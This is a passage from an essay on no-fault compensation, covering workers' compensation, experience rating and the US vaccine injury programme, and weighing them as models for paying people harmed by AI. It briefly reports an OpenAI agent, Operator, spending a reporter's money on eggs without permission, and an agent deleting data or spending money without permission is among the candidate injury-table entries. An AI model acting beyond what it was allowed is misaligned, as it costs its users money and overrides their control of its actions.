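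Evidence from malpractice suits supports that argument, since the cost and delay there came largely from disputes over fault. The usual objection is that strict liability drives useful products off the market, and Scherer accepts that some companies would leave an industry rather than face it. Scherer therefore reserves it for systems that skip certification. Under a flat rule like Trahan's, developers would still benefit from preventing accidents, because they would pay for fewer of them, but they would get no legal credit for opening their files to an inspector beforehand. Claimants would also still have to prove that the agent did the damage, which requires someone to have kept the logs.

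## Workers' compensation boards

Under a strict liability rule like the one in Representative Trahan's bill, injured people would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to sue. American states went further for workplace injuries, eliminating most lawsuits as well as the need to prove carelessness. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, count 43 states that adopted workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921, with support from workers, employers and insurers.

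### The bargain

Until then, an injured worker had to prove the employer's negligence, and even a negligent employer owed nothing if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. The economic historian Price Fishback writes that the vast majority of cases settled before trial and that a substantial number of workers got nothing. On average, the family of someone killed at work could expect about half a year's earnings.

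Under the new laws the employer pays for any accidental injury that arises from the job, whoever was at fault. A schedule fixes the amount, usually as a share of the worker's wage for a set number of weeks. In return, compensation becomes the exclusive remedy, so the worker can't also sue the employer over the same injury. New Jersey's law of 1911 gave a widow with children 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, a maximum of about two and a half years of his pay. In 1915 only 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing. Employers in non-union coal mining and lumber passed part of the cost on to workers through lower wages.

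New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory workers' compensation law, and the state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another. On 2 September 1914, Jacob White, a night watchman guarding tools and materials for a new railway station, died in an accident at work, and a state commission awarded his widow compensation under the new law. The railroad challenged the law, arguing that it took the company's property without due process by making it pay even if nobody had done wrong.

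In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law. Justice Mahlon Pitney set out the arguments for it, including the claim that the causes of industrial accidents were often "so obscure and complex" that nobody could establish the facts. People now make the same complaint about neural networks. Pitney reasoned that lost earnings were a business expense, like repairing broken machinery, and that both sides had gained something. Employers lost their defences but no longer faced open-ended damages, while workers gave up the chance of a large verdict for a smaller, certain sum. He added that the ruling did not mean any scale of payment, however low, would be acceptable.

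### One claim, from report to appeal

New York's current procedure grew out of the law that White's widow used. Suppose a warehouse worker who earns $900 a week loses an index finger in a conveyor belt.

1. The worker tells the employer within 30 days, and the employer reports the injury to its insurer and to the state's Workers' Compensation Board.
2. The insurer has about 18 days to start paying or dispute the claim. It can argue that the injury happened somewhere else or is less disabling than the worker says. It can't argue that the worker was careless.
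3. The worker's doctor files medical reports, and the insurer may have a doctor of its own choosing examine the hand.
4. If the two sides still disagree, a judge who works for the board hears the evidence without a jury.
5. Either side can appeal to a panel of three board members, and then to a state appeals court, which accepts the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

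New York's schedule values the loss of an index finger at 46 weeks of pay, at two-thirds of the worker's normal wage. For a worker who earned $900 a week, the award would be 46 × $600, or $27,600, minus any weekly payments already received. The board finds only that the job led to the injury. It does not decide fault, so it does not ask whether the belt should have had a guard, and the award would be the same whether the employer was careful or reckless.

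Workers' compensation boards decide a narrow question that is fairly easy to answer correctly. Mary Conyngton surveyed the families of workers killed in Ohio and Connecticut in 1915 and recorded what they received. Fishback and Kantor calculated what the law entitled the families to, and found that payments averaged 98.8% of that amount in Ohio and 99.9% in Connecticut. In American malpractice claims, the outcome matched the reviewing doctors' judgment in only 73% of cases. The comparison favors the boards, because a death at work is hard to dispute and both states had commissions to make employers pay.

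### What a bad record costs

Since the board does not assign fault, the pressure to prevent accidents has to come mainly from the price of insurance. Insurers group firms by type of work and charge each group an average rate on its payroll. Under a practice called experience rating, they then multiply each firm's premium by a modifier based on how its claims compare with those of similar firms. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates the modifiers in most states, and according to its *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), 740,000 employers qualify for one.

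The simplest modifier would be actual losses divided by expected losses. In practice the formula gives more weight to how often accidents happen than to what each one costs, because the cost depends heavily on luck. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* describes how it splits each claim at a threshold, which was $18,000 in most states when NCCI wrote the guide. The part below the threshold, the primary loss, counts in full, and the excess above it counts only in part:

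*modifier = (primary losses + W × excess losses + (1 − W) × expected excess losses + B) ÷ (expected losses + B)*

W is the weight given to the firm's own excess losses, and it rises with firm size. B is a constant that limits how much one accident can change a small firm's premium.

NCCI's guide compares two firms with $50,000 of claims each, one from a single accident and the other from ten accidents that cost $5,000 each. The remaining figures here are invented. Each firm would pay $40,000 a year at the average rate, and its expected losses over three years are $60,000, half of them primary and half excess. W is 0.1 and B is $30,000.

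| | No claims | One claim of $50,000 | Ten claims of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $0 | $18,000 | $50,000 |
| Excess losses | $0 | $32,000 | $0 |
| Modifier | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Yearly premium | $25,300 | $34,800 | $47,600 |
| Extra premium over three years, compared with no claims | | $28,300 | $66,700 |

A claim normally counts for three years, so the firm with ten small accidents pays more in extra premiums than the accidents cost. According to Neuhauser (2012), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, a small employer's premiums rise by $12,000 over three years after one claim of $3,700. This gives employers equally strong reasons to prevent small accidents and to hide them.

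Some states adjust the formula further. Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) insures employers itself. According to its *Experience Rating*, L&I charges an employer the average cost of a death claim instead of the actual cost, because the actual cost depends on the number and ages of the worker's survivors, which are unrelated to workplace hazards.

### Did workplaces become safer?

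Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that miners' death rates were about 28% higher where a workers' compensation law was in force, or roughly one more death a year for every 690 miners. The comparison allowed for differences in mining regulation, coal prices, cutting machines, days worked and strikes. Another economist, Buffum, found a rise of 19% in a separate sample. Better reporting might explain part of the increase, though deaths are much harder to conceal than minor injuries.

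Fishback and Kantor's explanation depends on who could prevent a roof fall. Mine owners paid loaders by the ton, so a miner earned more if he filled the car before setting new props under the roof. Under the old law he had a reason to be careful, because the owner could blame him for the accident and pay nothing. Workers' compensation weakened that reason. It also gave the owner a motive to prevent roof falls, but a supervisor needed a whole day to visit sixty men scattered through a mine, and paying the claims was cheaper than hiring enough supervisors.

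A factory foreman could visit sixty workers in about two hours, and the firm could install guards over its blades and gears. Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that workers' compensation reduced deaths in machinery accidents. The effect may be small, since Buffum reanalysed the same data with more control variables and in some versions could not rule out that there was no effect.

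The best-known modern estimate is more favourable. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 survey of American workers with new federal data on deaths at work and estimated that the death rate would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a programme by 1982, so Viscusi and Moore had to infer the effect of abolishing the system from differences in how much it paid, which makes the direction of their estimate more reliable than its size.

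Both findings can be true, because compensation makes employers more careful and workers less so. Deaths should fall where the employer controls most of the danger, as in much of the economy that Viscusi and Moore studied, and rise where the worker controls it, as at the coal face. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* also predicts that higher benefits raise injury rates less in firms whose premiums closely follow their own injury records, and data from 25 manufacturing industries partly supported this. Even in mining, deaths did not always rise. Veljanovski (2021), in *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities*, found little evidence that two British liability reforms changed death rates.

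*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study from California's rating bureau, tested the effect of premiums more directly. It compared 14,757 employers whose experience modifier rose from below average to above it with 226,177 other rated employers. It left out the bad year that had caused the increase, to avoid mistaking a return to normal luck for an improvement. Claims in the first group fell 3% more than in the second after one year and 8% more by the third. The smallest firms barely responded. A first-ever rating seemed to cut claims by 17%, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

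The bureau has a stake in the result, and it counted claims, not injuries. Employers can also reduce claims by discouraging workers from filing them. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021), about half of the workers in British Columbia who lose time to a work injury or illness never report it to the province's compensation board, and employers had pressed or induced workers not to claim in 4% to 13% of cases. Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's appeal tribunal, concluded that enforcement against claim suppression is "virtually non-existent" (quoted in MacLeod, *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report*, 2025). Neuhauser, however, estimated that rating more small employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and attributed this to better safety, not to less reporting.

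A 50% claiming rate is low for a system that requires no proof of fault, but it is far higher than the rate of about 1.5% among New York patients who received negligent hospital care.

### Diseases that take decades

The law that the Supreme Court upheld covered accidents, and diseases only when an accident led to them. A man whose lungs fail after thirty years of breathing silica dust has no accident to report. He may have worked for five employers and smoked throughout, and the deadline for a claim may have passed before a doctor diagnosed him. States later extended their laws to occupational diseases, but workers usually still have to show that the job caused the illness.

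In 1980, the US Department of Labor told Congress that only about 5% of people severely disabled by occupational disease were receiving workers' compensation. J. Paul Leigh and John Robbins estimated in a 2004 *Milbank Quarterly* article that the system had missed between 46,000 and 93,000 deaths from work-related disease in 1999. Employers cover only about 20% of the financial cost of work-related injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation, according to a report by the federal workplace safety regulator, republished by the Teamsters union (2021). Injured workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest.

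Congress changed the burden of proof for pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust. Under the federal black lung programme, officials presume that the mines caused a miner's pneumoconiosis if he worked in them for at least ten years. The coal company can try to prove otherwise.

Asbestos claims also went to court, because the exclusive remedy protects only the employer and sick insulation workers could still sue asbestos manufacturers. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for one such worker, Clarence Borel, and thousands of suits followed. Lawyers in later cases obtained letters from the 1930s in which asbestos executives had discussed keeping the dangers quiet. Compensation boards had handled asbestos claims for decades without uncovering those letters, because no worker's payment depended on what a manufacturer knew.

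The harms that people allege against chatbots resemble a gradual disease like silicosis more than a sudden injury like a lost finger. A user's mental state worsens over months, and depression, drugs or trouble at home may have contributed. A presumption of causation like the one for black lung would make such claims much easier to prove, but the black lung presumption is based on long medical experience of what coal dust does to lungs, and nobody yet has comparable evidence about chatbots. Compensation laws also tend to restrict claims for psychological injury. Florida's, for example, generally provides no benefits for a mental injury caused by stress alone.

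### From claims to prevention

Other employers learn very little from a single award, but thousands of awards together are a useful record of how people get hurt. Washington State insures employers itself, so its Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) holds their claims in one place. L&I's research programme, Safety & Health Assessment & Research for Prevention (SHARP), which the state created in 1990, studies those claims. According to Washington L&I, SHARP is independent of the divisions that sell the insurance and enforce the safety rules. This should make firms more willing to let its researchers in.

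In one project, SHARP used claims from 1998 to 2002 to rank industries by their risk of severe and costly injuries, so that inspectors and trainers could start with those at highest risk. Washington L&I's *Predicting Future Claims* describes another project, which looks for the characteristics of construction firms that are likely to have claims in future, so that the department can help them before anyone is hurt. SHARP also matches claims with hospital records to find workers admitted within a day of an injury, and Washington L&I counted 537 of them in a single year. The hospital records add the severity of each injury to the claim's account of how it happened.

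Claims data alone rarely explain an accident, so the researchers also visit workplaces and interview workers and safety staff, according to Washington L&I's *About the SHARP Program*. These methods are sensible, but a good ranking of dangerous industries doesn't prove that the ranking reduced injuries.

### Who would pay for a chatbot's accidents?

Workers' compensation boards already have jurisdiction over some AI harms. A warehouse worker injured by an AI-controlled robot can claim compensation like any other injured worker, and the board would not need to determine why the robot moved. The worker can usually sue the robot's maker as well.

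A compensation scheme for harms outside work would first need someone to take the employer's place. Pitney's reasoning relied on two parties who had agreed to a common venture from which both hoped to gain. OpenAI and a paying subscriber loosely fit that description, but Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, had agreed to no such venture.

Employers can also control the danger. *Workers Compensation Experience Rating* quotes the actuary Paul Dorweiler, who thought experience rating suited workplace insurance because an employer can correct defective conditions and threaten to dismiss careless staff. An AI developer can correct a defective model, but the most it can do to a careless user is close their account.

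Like a factory foreman, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for danger by scanning conversations, though users lose some privacy. A company that releases a model for anyone to download is more like a mine owner, because it can't see what users do. Making it pay for harms might raise its costs or end its releases without making anyone safer.

Compensation could also make users less careful. Fishback and Kantor expect this effect to be weakest where the injury is painful. Knowing that a fund would cover the hospital bill would not lead anyone to eat sodium bromide, but guaranteed compensation might well lead a software firm to give a coding agent the password to its live database.

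The schedule of benefits would be harder to write. Lost earnings are a reasonable measure for Scott Winters, who had a job, but not for Adam Raine, who was 16. The New York law of 1914 set death benefits by the needs of dependants, so a schoolboy's parents would probably have received little beyond funeral costs. The law also excluded deaths that workers wilfully caused, and a similar exclusion would reopen the hardest dispute in the Raines' case. A scheme for AI would need fixed sums for a death or a diagnosed psychiatric illness, whatever the victim earned. It should also copy Washington's practice of charging the average cost of a death, so that children's deaths are not the cheapest for a developer.

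Rating developers by their record raises three problems. NCCI compares a firm with the average for its class, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The largest would probably insure themselves. Developers could also misclassify their products, for example by registering a companion chatbot as a writing tool. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) found evidence that American employers similarly list workers under safer job titles to cut premiums.

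The third problem is delay. Washington waits at least 18 months before a claim affects premiums so that it can estimate the claim's cost accurately. Under its schedule, an injury on 13 July 2025, the date of Winters's embolism, would first change a premium in January 2028, nearly two years after OpenAI retired the model he was using.

Insurers would find it easier to set premiums for companies that deploy AI than for those that build it. Thousands of clinics, shops and software firms use similar systems for similar work, so an insurer could calculate an average premium for each class of firm and adjust it for each firm's own claims. If insurers also recorded the model and version involved in each claim, they could charge more for the models with the worst records, and customers would complain to the developers.

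## The US vaccine injury programme and its AI imitators

Workers' compensation needs an employer to pay for it. Vaccine makers, like AI developers, sell to millions of people they never meet, so Congress funded the no-fault scheme it created in 1986 with a tax on every dose.

### A tax, a table and eight judges

In the early 1980s many parents blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for their children's seizures and brain damage. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, families filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress feared shortages and passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act to protect the supply and compensate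 the injured.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the manufacturer, and one of eight special masters decides it. The special masters are officers of the US Court of Federal Claims who hear only vaccine cases, so they learn the medicine through repetition. A trust fund financed by a tax on vaccines pays the awards. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which runs the programme for HHS, the tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shot is $2.25. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, usually even if the claim fails, and the lawyer may not take a share of the award.

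The programme covers 16 vaccines. For each one, the Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries and the period in which they must appear. A claimant whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although HHS can still try to prove that something else did.

Shoulder injuries are a typical table claim. Suppose a teacher gets a flu shot too high in her arm. Her shoulder hurts that evening, and seven months later she still can't lift her arm above her head.

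1. She files a petition with her vaccination and medical records. She has three years from her first symptom, but the injury must have lasted more than six months.
2. HRSA's medical staff check her records against the table. She must have had no earlier trouble with that shoulder, the pain must have begun within 48 hours and stayed in that shoulder, and no other condition may explain it.
3. The Justice Department files the government's position. If her doctor's first note dates the pain to the evening of the shot, HHS will probably concede. If the first note is three weeks old and gives no date, HHS may contest the claim, and the special master will have to weigh her family's testimony about when the pain began.
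4. The two sides agree on a sum, say $75,000 for pain and $5,000 for physiotherapy, and the special master approves it. The law caps payment for pain at $250,000.
5. She accepts the $80,000 and gives up her right to sue, or rejects it and keeps that right.

Nobody asks whether the person holding the needle was careless.

Margaret Althen's injury was not on the programme's table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines. In March 1997 she had a tetanus shot, and about two weeks later her right eye hurt and her sight blurred. Doctors diagnosed optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve behind the eye. The chief special master rejected her claim because she had no published research confirming that the vaccine could cause her illness. The Court of Federal Claims reversed his decision, and in 2005 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, also ruled for Althen. It held that a claimant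 must show a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between the two. Althen's expert testified that the vaccine could set off an immune attack on the nervous system. She had been healthy beforehand, and two weeks is about how long such a reaction takes. The court found this evidence sufficient without a published study.

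The Althen test is deliberately generous because the judges reasoned that Congress wanted claimants to be able to win in a field where complete proof rarely exists. As a result, the special masters sometimes award money for injuries that the vaccine didn't cause, and nobody can say how often.

### The bar on suing manufacturers

In return for the fund, claimants must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000. They can sue after rejecting the special master's judgment, or if there is no decision within 240 days. *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) removed most of the value of this right to sue. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, a month after HHS had removed her seizure disorder from the programme's injury table, and a special master rejected it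 in 2002. They then sued Lederle's successor, Wyeth, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the Act bars every claim over a vaccine's design. Claimants can still sue over badly made batches and, in a few cases, over warnings.

### Five thousand autism claims

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Some parents instead suspected thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 215 petitions in fiscal year 2001 and 2,592 in fiscal year 2003. More than 5,000 families eventually claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism.

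In July 2002 the chief special master grouped the claims into the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. A committee of the families' lawyers assembled the evidence on general causation and put forward test cases. The cases of Michelle Cedillo, Yates Hazlehurst and Colten Snyder tested the theory that thimerosal had weakened children's immune systems and let the measles virus in the MMR vaccine do damage. A different special master decided each case, and all three drew on a shared record that included thousands of pages of testimony and more than 900 medical articles.

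The families' strongest physical evidence came from a Dublin laboratory that reported measles virus in the guts of autistic children, including Michelle. Stephen Bustin, an expert on the laboratory's method, testified for the government. He had examined the laboratory's notebooks for a British lawsuit and found signs of contamination. The laboratory had also got positive results from samples in which its test should not have been able to detect the virus.

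On 12 February 2009 all three special masters rejected the claims. One of them, George Hastings, wrote that doctors "guilty, in my view, of gross medical misjudgment" had misled the Cedillos. In March 2010 the same three rejected a second set of test cases, in which the claimants blamed thimerosal alone. The Court of Federal Claims upheld the 2009 rulings, and the Federal Circuit upheld the two that reached it, though it criticised the government for making too little effort to obtain the data behind Bustin's testimony. HRSA recorded 4,342 dismissals in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, most of them presumably autism claims.

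The special masters reached the conclusion that the research supports, despite opposition from thousands of desperate families and a large public campaign. A Danish study of more than 537,000 children had found in 2002 that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism, and *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper a year after the first rulings. The procedure probably helped, because Bustin's work on the notebooks would have been hard to explain in thousands of separate trials, and each special master had to publish detailed reasons. But the epidemiology on autism was unusually good, so these rulings are weak evidence of how special masters decide claims like Althen's, where there are few or no studies.

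The families also had less access to evidence than plaintiffs in an ordinary court, because claimants in the programme have no right to discovery. In 2004 Hastings refused to order Merck to produce its internal files on the MMR vaccine. In a separate case in 2007, HHS conceded that vaccines had aggravated a rare metabolic disorder in a girl, Hannah Poling, who then developed features of autism. Campaigners took this as an admission about vaccines in general. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) lists an appeal by the Hazlehurst family, who were still trying to reopen their case 16 years after losing it.

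### What the figures show

Claimants filed more than 30,000 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. By then the programme had resolved 26,670 of them, compensated 13,310 and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. Overall, 50% of resolved petitions were compensated, but the rate has changed greatly over time. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they divide HRSA's annual totals, and an award and its legal fees can fall in different years.

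| Fiscal year | 1995 | 2005 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 180 | 735 | 803 | 1,300 |
| Petitions resolved | 713 | 291 | 673 | 1,307 |
| Share compensated | 24% | 19% | 78% | 80% |
| Average award | $616,000 | $860,000 | $402,000 | $138,000 |
| Claimants' legal fees per dollar awarded | 6 cents | 8 cents | 10 cents | 45 cents |

Congress designed the programme for children with catastrophic injuries. Since the flu vaccine was added in 2005, it has mostly served adults, who filed 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman. Their injuries are usually milder and easier to link to the shot, but legal fees have not fallen in proportion. The figure of 45 cents per dollar covers only the claimants' side and excludes the government's lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters. Overhead in American malpractice claims was 54 cents for both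 sides. The vaccine programme therefore no longer has a clear cost advantage over the courts, although its claimants keep their whole award.

Compensation doesn't establish causation either. Of the 1,452 petitions compensated in Pearlman's period, HHS conceded 592 and settled 691, and it settles without accepting that the vaccine caused the harm. Appeals are the main check on accuracy, since no independent doctors seem to have reviewed the files. The Court of Federal Claims decided about 50 claimants' appeals in the same period and sent seven back on entitlement, but it must accept a special master's findings of fact unless they are arbitrary.

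Congress gave the programme's special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but HRSA reports an average of two to three years. Settled claims took a median of 777 days, and the slowest took ten years. In September 2025, the eight special masters had more than 3,400 pending petitions between them, and only Congress can increase their number.

### Engstrom's study and the replies

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, used this record to test a proposal to move American malpractice cases into specialized health courts. Her *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015) concludes that the vaccine programme's simpler procedures had largely failed to make decisions faster or more predictable. Delays were worse then than they are now. A 2014 study by Congress's auditors, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), found that petitions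 filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, or three and a half excluding autism claims.

Engstrom gives four reasons. Some questions of causation are hard in any forum. Aids such as the table help less than reformers expect. Claimants and the government fight over which injuries belong in the scheme. Finally, American lawyers make any process adversarial. This last reason also leads Engstrom to doubt that foreign compensation boards show what would happen in the United States. New Zealand, for example, had fewer than 100 serious claims a year when it gave up malpractice suits.

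Dorit Reiss, a law professor in San Francisco, disputed the lesson and defended the programme in *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015). Reiss's *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms* gives the main reasons: lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market even when most plaintiffs were losing, and many injured people could never prove fault. Reiss also concedes that the programme needs more special masters and that its payment caps date from the 1980s.

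The two scholars are partly answering different questions. Engstrom is right that a statute can't guarantee a quick tribunal, and two to three years is hardly better than the three that an American malpractice claim takes from filing to decision. Reiss is right that the comparison leaves out people who would have received nothing in court. The best evidence for Reiss's point comes from a worse scheme, the separate programme for emergency products that covers COVID-19 vaccines. It requires "compelling, reliable, valid" scientific evidence of causation and gives claimants one year to file. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Both schemes are no-fault, but the CICP finds fewer than 2% of claims eligible, while the other compensates about 80% of the claims it resolves.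 The standard of proof can't explain the whole gap, because many CICP claimants never sent in their medical records.

### Pressure on the programme in 2025 and 2026

More families are now going through the programme to reach the courts. Hundreds have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), and one lawyer had started and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that anyone who misses the programme's filing deadline can't sue. Families have reason to leave the programme because they get discovery in court, and because the programme compensated only 25% of the resolved HPV petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, compared with 86% for flu.

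The other pressure comes from the Secretary of HHS, who is the defendant in every petition and also controls the table. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has held the post since February 2025. The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 that news reports had speculated that he might add autism or brain injuries to the table. Opponents could challenge such a change in court, but if it survived, the special masters would have to presume a link they rejected in 2009.

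On 8 October 2026 HHS announced a plan on vaccine injuries that includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). More reports could reveal a rare reaction sooner, but they could also make a safe vaccine look dangerous, because a report shows only that an illness followed a shot.

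### What manufacturers learn

The programme gives manufacturers almost no financial reason to make vaccines safer. The tax is the same for a vaccine with many compensated injuries and one with none, so the programme has no equivalent of an employer's experience rating. Manufacturers aren't parties to the claims and don't have to hand over their files. They can read the special masters' decisions, which the court must publish by law, but whatever a petitioner submits stays confidential unless the petitioner consents, as the Federal Circuit explained in *J.A.C. v. HHS* (2025).

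The claims have still produced useful lessons. HRSA's medical staff noticed a cluster of shoulder injuries among petitions and published 13 cases in 2010. HHS added the injury to the table in 2017. But that lesson was about where nurses and pharmacists should put the needle.

Other systems monitor vaccine safety, mainly the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which doctors, manufacturers and patients send reports. By July 1999 it had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants given RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that had been on sale for less than a year. Federal officials advised doctors to stop using it, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October, sooner than any compensation claim could have led to its withdrawal.

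The justices in *Bruesewitz* disagreed about whether such systems are enough. Antonin Scalia, for the majority, thought that federal regulators could oversee vaccine design without juries. Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that nobody would then make manufacturers keep up with better designs. Scalia's argument is reasonable for vaccines, since the Food and Drug Administration must approve each one before sale. No American agency approves chatbots or coding agents this way, so an AI fund that copied the bar on lawsuits would remove lawsuits as a check without having premarket approval as a safeguard.

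### Four AI schemes on the vaccine model

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Ha-Chi Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, proposes a compensation fund for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that a firm can test a new product under supervision. Tran argues that relaxed rules leave a victim with no broken rule to point to, and that a state that designs an experiment shares responsibility for its results. The state would therefore pay people harmed by AI tested in a sandbox without making them prove negligence or a defect. Firms would also remain strictly liable.

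The legal gap is narrower than Tran suggests. Britain's financial regulator, which launched the first sandbox in 2015, leaves firms fully liable to consumers. The fund would help most when a start-up has run out of money. It would also have an advantage over the vaccine programme, because the regulator already supervises the test and could refuse entry to any firm that doesn't keep full logs.

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (2025), Sie starts from the theory that lawsuits exist to let victims of wrongs hold the wrongdoers to account. On this view, a patient injured by AI has no claim if nobody breached a duty, and courts shouldn't stretch the law to create one. Sie would pay such patients from a programme modelled on the vaccine fund and keep lawsuits for cases where someone did wrong the patient.

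The figures for medical AI are much less favourable than those for vaccines. HRSA says that the programme has compensated about one person per million doses since 2006, though its own figures work out at nearly two. The eye-scan software at Moorfields was wrong on about 6 scans in 100. A tax of $1 a scan, which is more than the tax on a flu shot, would raise $260,000 a year from the hospital's 5,000 scans a week. That is less than two average vaccine awards. Most errors do no harm, but a medical AI fund would probably need a far higher tax. Patients would also still have to show that the error, rather than their disease, had injured them.

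ARI, the lobby group that calls liability protection a "carrot", has a third option, a "net" that would replace liability for harms by AI agents with quick no-fault payments. One of its examples is Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A net suits losses this small, which nobody would take to court, but a vaccine-style tribunal would be far too expensive for them. In 2025 the vaccine fund paid lawyers about $44,000 for each compensated claim. Small agent losses need something closer to an automatic refund, and unless the developer had to cover the refunds, it would have little reason to fix the fault.

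Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, deals with harms that cross borders. An Australian mayor, for example, considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Tran is much warier of public money here, because AI companies are commercial and a state fund could let them keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Tran makes an exception where the state is closely involved, such as in sandboxes. The paper examines nuclear accident cover as one alternative. Under a 1957 American law, reactor operators were strictly liable, private insurers paid up to a fixed limit, and the government provided backup cover.

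| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | What claimants needn't prove | What liability developers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | Tax on each dose | People with lasting injuries after a covered vaccine | Fault, and causation for table injuries | Mainly for badly made batches |
| Tran's sandbox fund | The state | People harmed by AI from a sandbox | Negligence or a defect | Strict liability |
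| Sie's medical fund | A fund on the vaccine model | Patients harmed by medical AI | Fault | For proven wrongs |
| ARI's net | A no-fault scheme | People harmed by AI agents | Fault | None |
| Nuclear model in Tran's 2026 paper | Insurers, then pooled funds, then states | Outsiders harmed across borders | Fault | Strict liability, with insurance |

All four remove the need to prove fault, but the vaccine programme's real shortcut is the table, which removes the need to prove causation.

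### Could anyone write a table of AI injuries?

A table entry works well when the listed injury is rare without the product. For any injury and time limit:

*share of listed cases that the product caused = extra cases ÷ (extra cases + cases that would have happened anyway)*

The US vaccine injury table presumes that a flu shot caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of nerve damage, if it begins 3 to 42 days later. The shot causes an estimated one or two cases per million doses. About 1.7 people per million would develop the syndrome in any six weeks without the shot, so the presumption is right in roughly 40% to 55% of cases. HHS accepts this knowingly, since HRSA explains that the table's entries reflect policy as well as science.

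A presumption of causation would work worse for psychosis after heavy chatbot use. Roughly 25 in 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, or about 21 per million each month. If chatbots caused five more per million heavy users each month (an invented figure), the presumption would be right in 5 of every 26 cases. The fund would mostly pay for illnesses that chatbots didn't cause, and the public would read each payment as proof that chatbots had caused the illness.

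| Possible entry | How often it happens without AI | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes data or spends money without permission | Almost never in the same logged session | Good |
| Poisoning by a substance that a chatbot recommended | Very rarely | Good, if the conversation survives |
| A tumour missed by software that reads scans | Often, since doctors miss tumours too | Poor |
| Psychosis or suicide after long conversations | Often | Poor without much better research |

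The man who ate sodium bromide would fit the second entry, except that his doctors never saw his chat log. A vaccination leaves a dated record at a clinic, but AI companies don't always keep conversations. A table for AI would need a rule that a company without logs can't contest the claimant's account of what the system did.

An AI injury table would also have to list types of system rather than versions, as the vaccine table lists "influenza" and not a particular year's shot. The table could then accommodate monthly updates, but careful and careless developers would pay the same tax unless the rate varied with the claims against them.

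Someone would have to maintain the list of compensable AI harms. In January 2021, days before a change of administration, HHS published a rule removing shoulder injuries from the vaccine injury table, and the new administration rescinded it before it took effect. AI companies spend heavily on lobbying and would have a strong interest in who controlled the list.

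## Arbitration and online tribunals for consumer claims

Congress had to pass a law to move vaccine claims out of the ordinary courts, but an AI company can do much the same with its users' claims by adding an arbitration clause to its terms of service. Users accept the clause by using the service, and a private arbitrator then hears most of their disputes with the company.

### What users agree to

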